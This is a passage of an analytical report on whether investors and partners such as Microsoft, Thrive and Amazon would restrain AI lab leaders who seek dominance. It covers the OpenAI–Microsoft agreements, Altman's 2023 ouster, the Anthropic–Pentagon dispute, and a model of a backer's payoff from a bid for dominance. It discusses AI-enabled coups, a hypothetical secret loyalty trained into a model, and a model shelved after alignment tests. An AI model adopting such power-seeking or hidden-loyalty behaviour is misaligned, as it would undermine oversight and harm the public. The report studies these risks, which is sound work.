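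The clause was meant to stop one profit-driven company from acquiring a technology as powerful as AGI for itself, according to The Decoder. But declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI would also have taken its newest models away from Microsoft, the only outside company with a right to use them. The clause therefore protected the public against Microsoft but made it easier for OpenAI's own leaders to keep AGI to themselves. Its value depended on the nonprofit board being willing and able to control those leaders.

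In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI added a financial test called "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI's AI would pass once the board found it capable of generating the maximum profits due to investors, which press reports put at about $100 billion. The Decoder explains that the ability to earn this much was enough, although heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes a model that has already earned it. Microsoft had to approve the method of calculation, so the board could not apply the test alone.

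Musk's lawyer told the court that the 2023 agreement extended Microsoft's access to include AGI, which seems to contradict the cut-off. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft could keep using AGI until the board declared it sufficiently profitable, but this is a guess.

OpenAI could use the clause in negotiations even if a declaration was unlikely. Suppose Microsoft valued its future access at $100 billion and saw a 10% chance that the board would end it. Microsoft could then justify giving up as much as $10 billion to have the clause removed.

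### The fight over restructuring

Microsoft's consent right dates from its first investment. An OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists the "Major Decisions" that needed approval from limited partners, the investors in OpenAI's for-profit arm. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. Approval required the support of partners who had contributed more than half of the capital between them. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so no Major Decision could pass without its support.

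In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would replace its capped-profit structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on deals, testified that Microsoft had no votes at OpenAI but that its approval rights covered this change. SoftBank's funding deadline gave Microsoft more leverage, because OpenAI couldn't meet it without Microsoft's consent.

By June 2025 Microsoft was withholding its approval, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by The Information. Microsoft wanted to remove the AGI clause and extend its licence beyond 2030, while OpenAI wanted to pay a smaller share of its revenue. Microsoft threatened to let the talks stall, since the existing contract entitled it to revenue and future profits. OpenAI was rumoured to be considering legal action against Microsoft for anti-competitive behaviour.

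Altman and Nadella also disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman suggested it was in sight, while Nadella dismissed this as hype and proposed a different test, 10% annual growth in the world economy. One compromise under discussion was to replace AGI in the contract with "artificial superintelligence", a higher threshold that OpenAI would reach later. Each man's view suited his company's position in the talks, so neither is good evidence of how advanced the technology was.

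Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A low valuation would help Microsoft because the restructuring had to turn its capped claim on profits into a percentage of the company. A $60 billion claim, for example, would convert into 34% of OpenAI at a valuation of $177 billion but only 17% at $353 billion. In September the two sides settled on 32.5%, which new investment reduced to about 27%.

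### What the October 2025 agreement settled

The companies signed the final agreement on 28 October. According to OpenAI (2025), Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim OpenAI's orders for new computing capacity before other suppliers could. OpenAI signed its $38 billion contract with Amazon six days later.

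The AGI clause survived in a weaker form. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Microsoft would then lose its exclusive rights, its share of revenue and its access to OpenAI's research methods, but it would keep a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models made after AGI. OpenAI's board could therefore no longer end Microsoft's access to future models on its own.

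*Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* points out that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, which left its criteria unclear. The panel's only announced task was to decide whether OpenAI had built AGI, and it had no announced power over what OpenAI's leaders then did with the technology.

By consenting, Microsoft also used up its main source of leverage. The announced terms give it no similar veto over the new corporation, whose directors the OpenAI Foundation appoints. Even the old veto applied only when OpenAI wanted to do something that required Microsoft's approval. Microsoft could not have used it to stop an executive from misusing a model, because that requires no merger or new corporate structure.

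### The amendment of April 2026

Amazon's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 tested what remained of Microsoft's exclusivity. Amazon was to be the only other cloud company distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. In a joint statement with Microsoft that day, OpenAI (2026) said that the agreement between the two companies was unchanged. Azure would still host all "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the system keeps no memory of earlier requests. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but did not sue, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026).

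Two months later Microsoft gave up the exclusivity. Under the amendment Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, though they still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but OpenAI may now license the same technology to others. In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of what it earns from reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026).

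OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts the cap at $38 billion and expects OpenAI to reach it around 2028. Reaching the cap would take $190 billion in revenue. PitchBook calculates that without the cap OpenAI could not start generating spare cash before its infrastructure bills peak, so the cap is a large financial concession by Microsoft.

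OpenAI can no longer end the payments by declaring AGI, because they now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this wording as the end of the AGI clause. GeekWire also reports that the companies removed the provision that could have cut Microsoft off from future models.

**How the main terms changed**

| Date | Microsoft's money and stake | Licence | Cloud | Revenue share | Effect of AGI |
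|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1bn, with a veto over major decisions | Commercial use of pre-AGI technology | Microsoft only | Not disclosed | OpenAI's board could end access to later models |
| January 2023 | Another $10bn, with a target return of $92bn on $13bn in all | Exclusive commercial rights, to 2030 | Microsoft only, later loosened | Both companies pay; OpenAI's rate 20% | A profit test added, with Microsoft approving the method |
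| October 2025 | About 27% of the shares | Models and products to 2032, exclusive until AGI; methods to 2030 at the latest | $250bn of new Azure orders; no right of first refusal | Continues until AGI | An expert panel must verify it; the licence to models survives |
| April 2026 | Remains a major shareholder | Models and products to 2032, not exclusive | Azure first, then any cloud | Only OpenAI pays, to 2030, up to a cap | Payments no longer depend on it |

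The amendment made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for customers, and Amazon quickly began offering OpenAI's models. But Microsoft still accounts for about a third of OpenAI's signed computing contracts. OpenAI had told investors in March that its business could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership, according to The Standard's *OpenAI warns Microsoft ties pose risk ahead of potential IPO CNBC reports*. A spokesperson called the warning a standard disclosure, though the size of the contracts suggests that the risk is real.

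Microsoft depends heavily on OpenAI too. According to Foley, OpenAI accounted for 45% of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfil in early 2026, or about $281 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue, about 11%, in the quarter that ended in September. Microsoft could rent some of OpenAI's capacity to others, but a break would cost it far more than in 2019, when it had only $1 billion at stake.

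### The licence as a counterweight

Microsoft's licence could also restrain OpenAI's leaders without any threat from Microsoft, because a lab's leaders have less of an advantage if another company can use the same model and has the chips to run it. The Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups recommends this kind of shared access, which Microsoft obtained for commercial reasons.

Nadella described the licence as a fallback in November 2023, when OpenAI's future was in doubt. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he told a magazine, according to The American Bazaar. He later testified that he had wanted to assure customers that Microsoft's products would keep working, so the remark is weak evidence that Microsoft could have replaced OpenAI's research.

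The October 2025 agreement divides OpenAI's technology into two groups. Microsoft has rights to the models and products until 2032. Its access to OpenAI's research methods would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel verified AGI. The announcement excludes from this shorter limit the models' weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), their architecture and the code for running and adjusting them. Lockwood found the wording unclear about whether Microsoft has rights to both groups. It most likely does, since a time limit on research rights would be pointless if Microsoft had none.

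OpenAI's definition of research also includes models that it intends only for internal use. A leader who wanted exclusive access to the strongest model would keep it internal, so it would count as research. Under the October terms, Microsoft had a right to such models but would lose that right once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would then still have access to the models OpenAI sold, but not to any stronger ones it held back.

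The April announcement renews Microsoft's rights to models and products but doesn't mention research methods, internal models or the panel that was to verify AGI. If the October terms for research still apply, Microsoft can see internal models until 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if that happens first. If the companies have also abolished the panel, Microsoft would keep that access until 2030 even if OpenAI reached AGI, which would make the licence a better counterweight than before.

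Suppose OpenAI is 12 months ahead of its competitors. Microsoft receives each new model two months after OpenAI finishes it and needs another month to put it into service, so it is only three months behind. If OpenAI's leaders hide a model for nine months, Microsoft falls 12 months behind, as far as a competitor without a licence. The licence would shorten OpenAI's lead over Microsoft only if OpenAI handed over its models promptly.

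OpenAI has not always shared what Microsoft thought it was owed. Mustafa Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired partly to reduce its dependence on OpenAI, complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, according to The Decoder. Microsoft had a right to OpenAI's methods, but its teams struggled to understand techniques such as chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and needed help from the people who had invented them.

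Microsoft also had to accept limits on its own research. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the old contract barred Microsoft from developing AGI until 2030. TechRepublic describes a narrower ban on using OpenAI's research to develop AGI. Since October 2025, Microsoft has been free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI is declared, its models are subject to compute thresholds, based on how much computing goes into a model. The companies have not published the numbers or explained what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but they did say that the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. Microsoft could therefore build a model as large as OpenAI's best of 2025, but might face restrictions on a much larger one. This makes it easier for Microsoft to keep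 up with OpenAI than to overtake it, at least with OpenAI's own methods.

Microsoft has begun to build its own models, as Sweezy (2026) reported in June in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. These may be a more durable counterweight than the licence, because OpenAI can't withhold them and they won't expire in 2032, as the licence will. They would also still work if OpenAI's models had a hidden flaw. For example, if someone at OpenAI had trained a secret loyalty into a model, Microsoft's licensed copy would have it too, although Microsoft could check the copy for such a loyalty.

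A second company with the same technology isn't necessarily a safeguard. Microsoft might cooperate with OpenAI's leaders, or it might seek dominance itself, a possibility assumed in the AGI clause. The April amendment lets more companies hold the technology, but only if OpenAI chooses to license it to them.

### Limits on OpenAI's leaders

The published terms mostly determine who may use and sell OpenAI's technology and who receives the money. None prohibits OpenAI's leaders from using a model in a particular way or allows Microsoft to stop a training run. The October agreement requires "appropriate safety guardrails" for models made after AGI, but this condition applies to Microsoft's licence. The companies have published only summaries of the 2025 and 2026 agreements, so the full contracts could contain other restrictions.

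Microsoft's veto over major decisions came closest to restraining OpenAI's leaders. Microsoft could have used it to stop them from merging the for-profit arm with another company or dissolving it. Musk's lawyers argued that this amounted to control, noting that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98% of the arm's capital. Nadella testified that the agreements gave Microsoft broad access to technology but no operational control, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026). Both descriptions can be accurate, because the veto gave Microsoft a great deal of power over OpenAI's structure but little over its daily decisions.

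Wetter testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request for approval. The right may still have mattered, since OpenAI had reason to negotiate before it asked formally. The 2025 talks are better evidence of Microsoft's priorities. OpenAI badly needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft's reported demands concerned how long its rights would last and whether AGI would end them. The safety commitments in the restructuring came from the attorneys general, not from Microsoft.

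OpenAI's early investors had little standing to enforce its mission. A 2018 investor term sheet, one of the exhibits The Verge lists, put the mission ahead of profit and specified that the nonprofit board owed its duties only to the nonprofit. If Microsoft invested on the same terms a year later, it accepted that the board could act against its interests for the sake of the mission, but gained no right to intervene if the board neglected the mission.

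The October agreement also lets OpenAI give American national security agencies access to its models through any cloud, so its leaders can now deal with those agencies without Microsoft. It also allows OpenAI to release the weights of some models, which outsiders could then download and examine. OpenAI decides which of the eligible models to release, so its leaders could keep the strongest ones private.

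## What backers did when leadership was contested

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned as chief executive five days later. Microsoft helped bring him back, although it had no vote at OpenAI and no seat on its board, and its veto over major decisions evidently did not cover the choice of chief executive. The public record of this conflict is unusually full because most of the people involved later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit.

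### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November, four of the six members of the nonprofit's board voted to dismiss Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The only reason they gave publicly was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them.

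In a report for the other directors, Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes a deposition in which McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior managers. She had believed that OpenAI's structure could withstand investor pressure, but it needed managers who kept the board informed. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media.

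The directors prepared in secret. The night before they fired Altman, they told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. She called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. By Friday night Brockman had resigned, along with the head of research and several other researchers. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees were promising to follow, as GeekWire found in the court documents.

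Investors began to press for Altman's return within a day. Thrive Capital, the largest investor after Microsoft, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. According to NDTV, Thrive had not yet sent the money and told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO* reports that Microsoft and Thrive were helping to organise the campaign for his return, and that Altman wanted a new board if he came back. The investment firm Tiger Global also joined the campaign.

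Thrive's money would have gone to the people selling shares, so withholding it threatened the staff's payouts but not OpenAI's ability to pay its bills. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, an average of $1.3 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees if they had been the only sellers. Anyone hoping to sell now had a financial reason to want Altman back.

Beltran (2023) reported that some venture firms also considered suing the board because they feared their investment would become worthless if Altman moved to Microsoft. Their case would have been weak if the 2018 terms still applied, since those terms made the directors answerable only to the nonprofit.

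Microsoft made the most important move. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., to employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the whole team at about $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee, mostly to match pay and shares that employees had not yet fully earned. The total was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. On Sunday night OpenAI's board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Satya Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

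BNN Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was also willing to see Altman return to OpenAI if the existing directors resigned and the company changed its governance. Nadella later testified that he had wanted to stop the team from joining Google or Musk or starting their own company. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

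Microsoft had other means of pressure. Semafor reported that weekend that Microsoft had paid only a fraction of its latest $10 billion investment and would provide much of the rest as cloud computing. But in the texts the court released, Microsoft's executives discussed jobs and directors. Nadella was meanwhile assuring customers that their service would continue. Cutting off OpenAI's computing would have damaged Microsoft's own products.

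On Monday the employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day 747 of 770 (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever had changed sides by then. The signatories also alleged, AP (2023) reported, that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. A charity that exists to benefit humanity could defend that position, but it was unlikely to reassure employees whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

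Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat much easier to believe. Suppose an employee owns shares worth $5 million if most colleagues stay and nothing if most leave. Without another offer, quitting alone costs the employee $5 million. If Microsoft promises to replace the shares, the employee loses nothing by leaving, and staying becomes the risky choice because the others may leave. Microsoft never had to spend the $25 billion because the directors gave in first.

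OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The share sale went ahead at the same $86 billion valuation, according to Best of AI.

### Microsoft's part in choosing the directors

During Tuesday's negotiations, Altman texted Microsoft's executives to ask what they thought of possible directors. They discussed 14 candidates with him and vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The court first released the messages with most names blacked out, and the jury saw a fuller version in May 2026.

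Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, as a candidate for the board. He suggested Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out the Amazon connection. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had objected to both candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reports. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March.

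Microsoft didn't get everything it wanted. Its president, Brad Smith, thought former Treasury secretary Larry Summers was too mercurial and called him a risky choice for the board. Altman said he would accept Summers to save the company and asked whether Microsoft could too. Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers became one of the three initial directors, with D'Angelo and the software executive Bret Taylor. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor received a voting seat.

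Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that a for-profit corporation had been "essentially choosing" the directors of a charity, according to California Insider. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Neither Greene nor Gordon was appointed, so the objections to them look like vetoes, though the outgoing directors may have had their own doubts. Summers's appointment suggests that Microsoft would give way when a deal depended on it.

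When Microsoft vetted candidates for OpenAI's board, Nadella looked for steadiness and checked for links to rivals. Asked why none of his suggestions had a background in AI safety, he replied that he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". A large investor would be expected to protect $13 billion this way, but it is a poor way to find directors who would stand up to a powerful chief executive.

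The new directors then supervised the inquiry into Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month.

### Who decided the outcome

On one reading, investors overrode a check on an executive. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman, and they used it because they could no longer trust what he told them. Microsoft then offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, Thrive held back its money, and both wanted the directors who had resisted investors to leave. A future director would learn that dismissing a successful chief executive is hopeless unless the largest backer agrees.

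Others blame the directors and give the staff most of the credit for Altman's return. The board never gave employees a specific reason for the dismissal, and it appointed two interim chief executives in three days. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signatories' complaint that the directors had replaced Murati against the company's interests. Sutskever, who still defends the decision to dismiss Altman, testified that his colleagues had rushed, lacked experience and received poor legal advice. He supported reinstatement, which he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

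The order of events supports part of each account. Researchers resigned on Friday, and many others threatened to, before Microsoft had offered them anything. Microsoft's offer therefore didn't start the staff revolt, and Altman might have led the staff to a new company funded by other investors. But Microsoft's public offer gave nearly all of them somewhere to go together, at once and without losing their shares. The directors might have kept the lab running after losing a few dozen researchers, but they could not run it with 23 employees.

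On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders betray a charity.

Microsoft and Thrive worked for Altman's return before they had found out what he was supposed to have done. Nadella testified that no director had ever given him a specific explanation beyond the public statement. The backers' first concern was to keep the team together, and siding with its leader was the quickest way to do that. The episode therefore does not establish that Microsoft would protect a chief executive it knew to be dangerous. If the board had had evidence of a crime and shared it with Microsoft and the staff on the first day, the weekend might have gone very differently.

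### Founders whom investors removed

Investors have forced out founders with strong voting rights at other technology companies. Travis Kalanick, the chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber, resigned in June 2017 after five shareholders, including the venture firm Benchmark and the fund manager Fidelity, demanded it. The New York Times reported that the five held about 40% of the votes. Kalanick himself held about 16%, by Benchmark's later count. He also had allies among the other early holders and the right to fill three additional board seats.

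The five investors could not outvote Kalanick. *Super Pumped* (2019), a history of Uber by the journalist Mike Isaac, reports that two Benchmark partners delivered a letter to his hotel in Chicago demanding his resignation, and that the investors were ready to make the demand public if he refused. Uber had lost about $2.8 billion in 2016, excluding its business in China, so it would need to raise more money from investors who would see the news coverage. Kalanick resigned that night.

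Uber's investors had tolerated its defiance of local taxi rules in many cities and profited from the growth that followed. Benchmark and the others acted only after lawbreaking and scandal began to threaten the value of their shares. In 2017, a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment at the company, Google's sister company Waymo sued over stolen trade secrets, and federal prosecutors began to investigate software that Uber had used to evade inspectors.

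Kalanick also kept some power after he resigned. Benchmark sued him that August to cancel the three board seats he controlled, and in September he filled two of them without consulting the other directors. Uber's board then agreed to abolish the extra votes of early shareholders, including Kalanick, as part of an investment by SoftBank. Reducing his voting power took months and required another large backer's money, although removing him as chief executive had taken a day.

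Adam Neumann of the office-rental company WeWork had more formal power. His shares carried 20 votes each, enough to let him dismiss the whole board. In August 2019 WeWork published its plans for a stock market listing, and investors objected to its losses and to the extent of his control. The company had been valued at $47 billion in January, and by September its bankers were discussing a valuation of less than $20 billion. SoftBank, which had invested more than $10 billion, wanted him out. On 24 September Neumann resigned and agreed to cut his votes to three a share.

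WeWork was running out of cash. Banks had promised it a $6 billion loan if it raised at least $3 billion from the listing, so it lost both when the listing failed. If Neumann had used his votes to stay, he would have controlled a bankrupt company. SoftBank rescued WeWork the next month and offered Neumann a package of share purchases, credit and consulting fees worth up to about $1.7 billion, though SoftBank later paid less.

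Kalanick at Uber and Neumann at WeWork both gave in because investors could destroy something they wanted more than their jobs. Neumann lost his job despite his voting control, which is encouraging for anyone worried about the founders' voting majority at Anthropic. But both companies were losing heavily and needed their investors' help. Anthropic has enough cash to cover its next year of commitments, and a lab on the verge of dominance would easily find new investors. An executive who wanted power more than money would also have little use for an exit package like the one SoftBank offered Neumann.

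Uber's staff also responded differently from OpenAI's. After Kalanick resigned, more than 1,000 Uber employees, fewer than a tenth of the workforce, signed a petition for his return. Uber could hire other managers, and its drivers kept driving. At OpenAI, nearly all employees threatened to leave, and few people elsewhere knew how to build its models.

### What usually leads investors to replace a founder

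Removing a founder is common in ordinary startups. *Do Founders Control Start-Up Firms that Go Public?* (Brian Broughman and Jesse Fried, 2020) covers about 18,000 startups. At 60% of those that went public, the founder was no longer chief executive. Of the founders who still held the job, only half kept it for another three years. When a startup first took venture capital, its founder had a 0.4% chance of eventually controlling a listed company for three years.

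The leaders of the large AI companies are therefore rare exceptions, and figures for all startups are a poor guide to how easily investors could replace them. Most founders in the study had given venture funds board seats and strong voting rights. Investors were so keen to buy into Amodei's company that he and his co-founders sold much of it without giving up control of the general vote.

Founders can be replaced because of success as well as failure. Noam Wasserman's *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), a study of 202 internet startups, found that founders were more likely to lose their position after they finished developing the product and after each new round of funding. Once the product was finished, the company needed someone who could sell and manage, and new funding brought in investors with the power to insist on a change.

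Investors also need a suitable successor. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (2018), by Michael Ewens and Matt Marx, found that replacing a founder improved a startup's performance. Startups that replace a founder do worse on average than those that do not, but investors intervene most often when a company is struggling. To isolate the effect of replacement, Ewens and Marx used changes that 14 American states made between 1995 and 2016 to their laws on non-compete agreements, which bar employees from joining a rival. These laws affect how easily a startup can recruit an experienced executive, but not how good its founder is.

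That result helps explain why investors would fight a founder over poor management, but not why they would fight one who is making them rich by dangerous means. All three studies measure business results or changes of control, so they don't show how often investors have removed a leader to protect the public. At Uber, the financial motive overlapped with the public interest because prosecutors and regulators had made the company's misconduct expensive. Investors may help protect the public from misconduct at an AI lab in the same way if the authorities act first.

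### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026 Anthropic's backers faced a different kind of conflict, in which the US government was trying to make the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, give way. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted AI companies to let it use their models for all lawful purposes. Amodei insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems.

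According to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, any company that worked for the government would now have to give up Anthropic's products entirely, even for its private customers. The company replied that he had no authority over work outside defence contracts. Anthropic's military contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of its annual revenue, but about 80% of its revenue came from business customers, many of which also sold to the government. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) noted that Hegseth's language also threatened Anthropic's chip supply, since NVIDIA does business with both the military and Anthropic.

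*Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a meeting between Hegseth and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) covers the investors' private talks. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* reports what the cloud companies told customers. Microsoft (2026) stated its position in a court brief.

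**How Anthropic's backers responded, March 2026**

| Backer | In private | In public or to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side with Hegseth, and discussed the dispute with Amodei | Kept selling Claude outside defence work; belongs to a trade group that wrote to Hegseth |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Kept selling Claude outside defence work; asked the court to suspend the designation |
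| Google | Not reported | Kept selling Claude outside defence work |
| NVIDIA | Not reported | Belongs to the same trade group |
| Lightspeed and Iconiq, venture firms | Spoke to Anthropic's executives and looked for a solution with other investors | Not reported |

The trade group's letter expressed concern about using the designation in a procurement dispute but did not name Anthropic. Some investors also contacted people they knew in the administration. Their public silence is hard to interpret. One investor told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked for silence.

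Investors disagreed about Amodei's conduct. Some told Reuters that he had antagonised officials he should have cultivated, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he could no longer give way without alienating employees and customers. Mathews (2026) interviewed six investors for *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* and found the same division. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Because Anthropic had about 270 smaller holders, its investors were very unlikely to agree on a single position.

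Microsoft gave the strongest public support. On 10 March, the day after Anthropic sued, it asked the judge for a temporary order protecting existing contracts. The department had given itself six months to replace Claude but had given its contractors no time, so Microsoft would have had to rebuild products immediately. Microsoft also argued that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance or start a war on its own, a position close to Amodei's two exceptions. But most of the brief concerns the costs to contractors, and Microsoft's main request was for time to negotiate.

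None of these accounts describes a backer threatening to withhold chips or money unless Amodei compromised. Investors had reason to want a settlement, but he refused to drop his exceptions. This is modest evidence that a lab's leader can resist backers' advice when the company is growing quickly. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $19 billion at the time of the dispute and $68 billion by the third quarter.

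Courts later split over the designation. In August a federal judge in California ruled it illegal, finding that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

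If contractors had obeyed Hegseth's broadest demand, it could have forced Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA to withdraw from Anthropic together. Suppliers would struggle to organise such a withdrawal themselves. A government could use the same power against an executive who was seeking dominance, or against one who refused to help the government gain too much power. Amazon's caution with Hegseth suggests that a backer with large public contracts may not resist the government in either case.

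### Delays in 2026

Later that year both labs postponed important work, giving investors a chance to punish them for being cautious. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI also put off its stock market listing, which it now plans for 2027. That delay affected backers more directly, since they would have to wait longer to sell their shares easily.

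The funding that arrived in November valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from about $852 billion after the round that closed in March. The increase reflects many other developments in those months, including rapid revenue growth, so it is weak evidence that investors approved of the decision to shelve the model. It does suggest that one missed release had not seriously damaged OpenAI's ability to raise money.

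On 30 November, ten days after Anthropic's public offering closed, Amodei announced that the company would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

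Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). At the offering price, a rise of that size would add about $75 billion to the value of the company's 13 billion shares. Investors may have welcomed the delay as a sign of careful management. They may also have been responding to weekend rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, or to the proposals in Amodei's announcement for laws that would slow Anthropic's competitors.

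The delay also did little harm to Anthropic's business. Customers could keep using the existing models, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. The founders held a voting majority, so they could have gone ahead even if the shares had fallen. Shareholders have not yet had to decide whether they would accept a delay long enough for a competitor to take Anthropic's customers.

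## Whether backers profit from a bid for dominance

In the conflicts so far, backers have mostly judged a lab's leaders by how they affected the company's value. A bid for dominance could raise that value more than any new product, which gives backers a reason to help. But if the bid succeeded, the leaders might no longer have to pay anyone, including the backers who hold shares in the company.

### What a shareholder could gain or lose

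A shareholder owns a fraction of whatever the lab wins. Lichtenberg values Amazon's Anthropic shares at about $161 billion at the offering price. If Anthropic drove its competitors out of business and became ten times as valuable, Amazon's stake would be worth about $1.6 trillion. If the attempt ruined Anthropic, Amazon would lose its $161 billion, but because shareholders have limited liability, it would not have to pay Anthropic's creditors or anyone Anthropic had harmed.

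Suppose a failed bid by Anthropic did $2 trillion of damage to other people. The victims could sue Anthropic until its money ran out, but they could not normally collect the rest from Amazon, one of its shareholders, unless Amazon had knowingly helped. Because their losses are limited in this way, shareholders can gain from a gamble that makes society poorer on average.

Shares, loans and contracts are only worth something if their owners can enforce them. In 1672 Charles II of England suspended payments on much of the Crown's debt and ruined several of the bankers who had lent to him. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that lenders trusted the government far more after Parliament gained control over the Crown in 1688. Government debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million in nine years, though war also explains much of the borrowing.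 Kings had some reason to repay because they would need to borrow again, but a leader whose AI could supply almost everything would not have that reason.

OpenAI once advised its investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. The company also warned them that it would be hard to predict what role money would play after AGI.

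### A model of the backer's choice

A backer deciding whether it wants a bid to go ahead can compare the expected value of its shares in each case. Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The comparison needs five quantities:

- s, the fraction of the lab that the backer owns
- V, the lab's present value, which it keeps if its leaders make no bid
- W, the lab's value if it becomes dominant
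- p, the chance that the bid succeeds
- q, the chance that the leaders, having succeeded, ignore outsiders' claims

Assume that a failed bid leaves the shares worthless. Without a bid, the backer's shares are worth sV. With one, their expected value is sp(1 − q)W. The backer prefers the attempt if

p(1 − q)W > V

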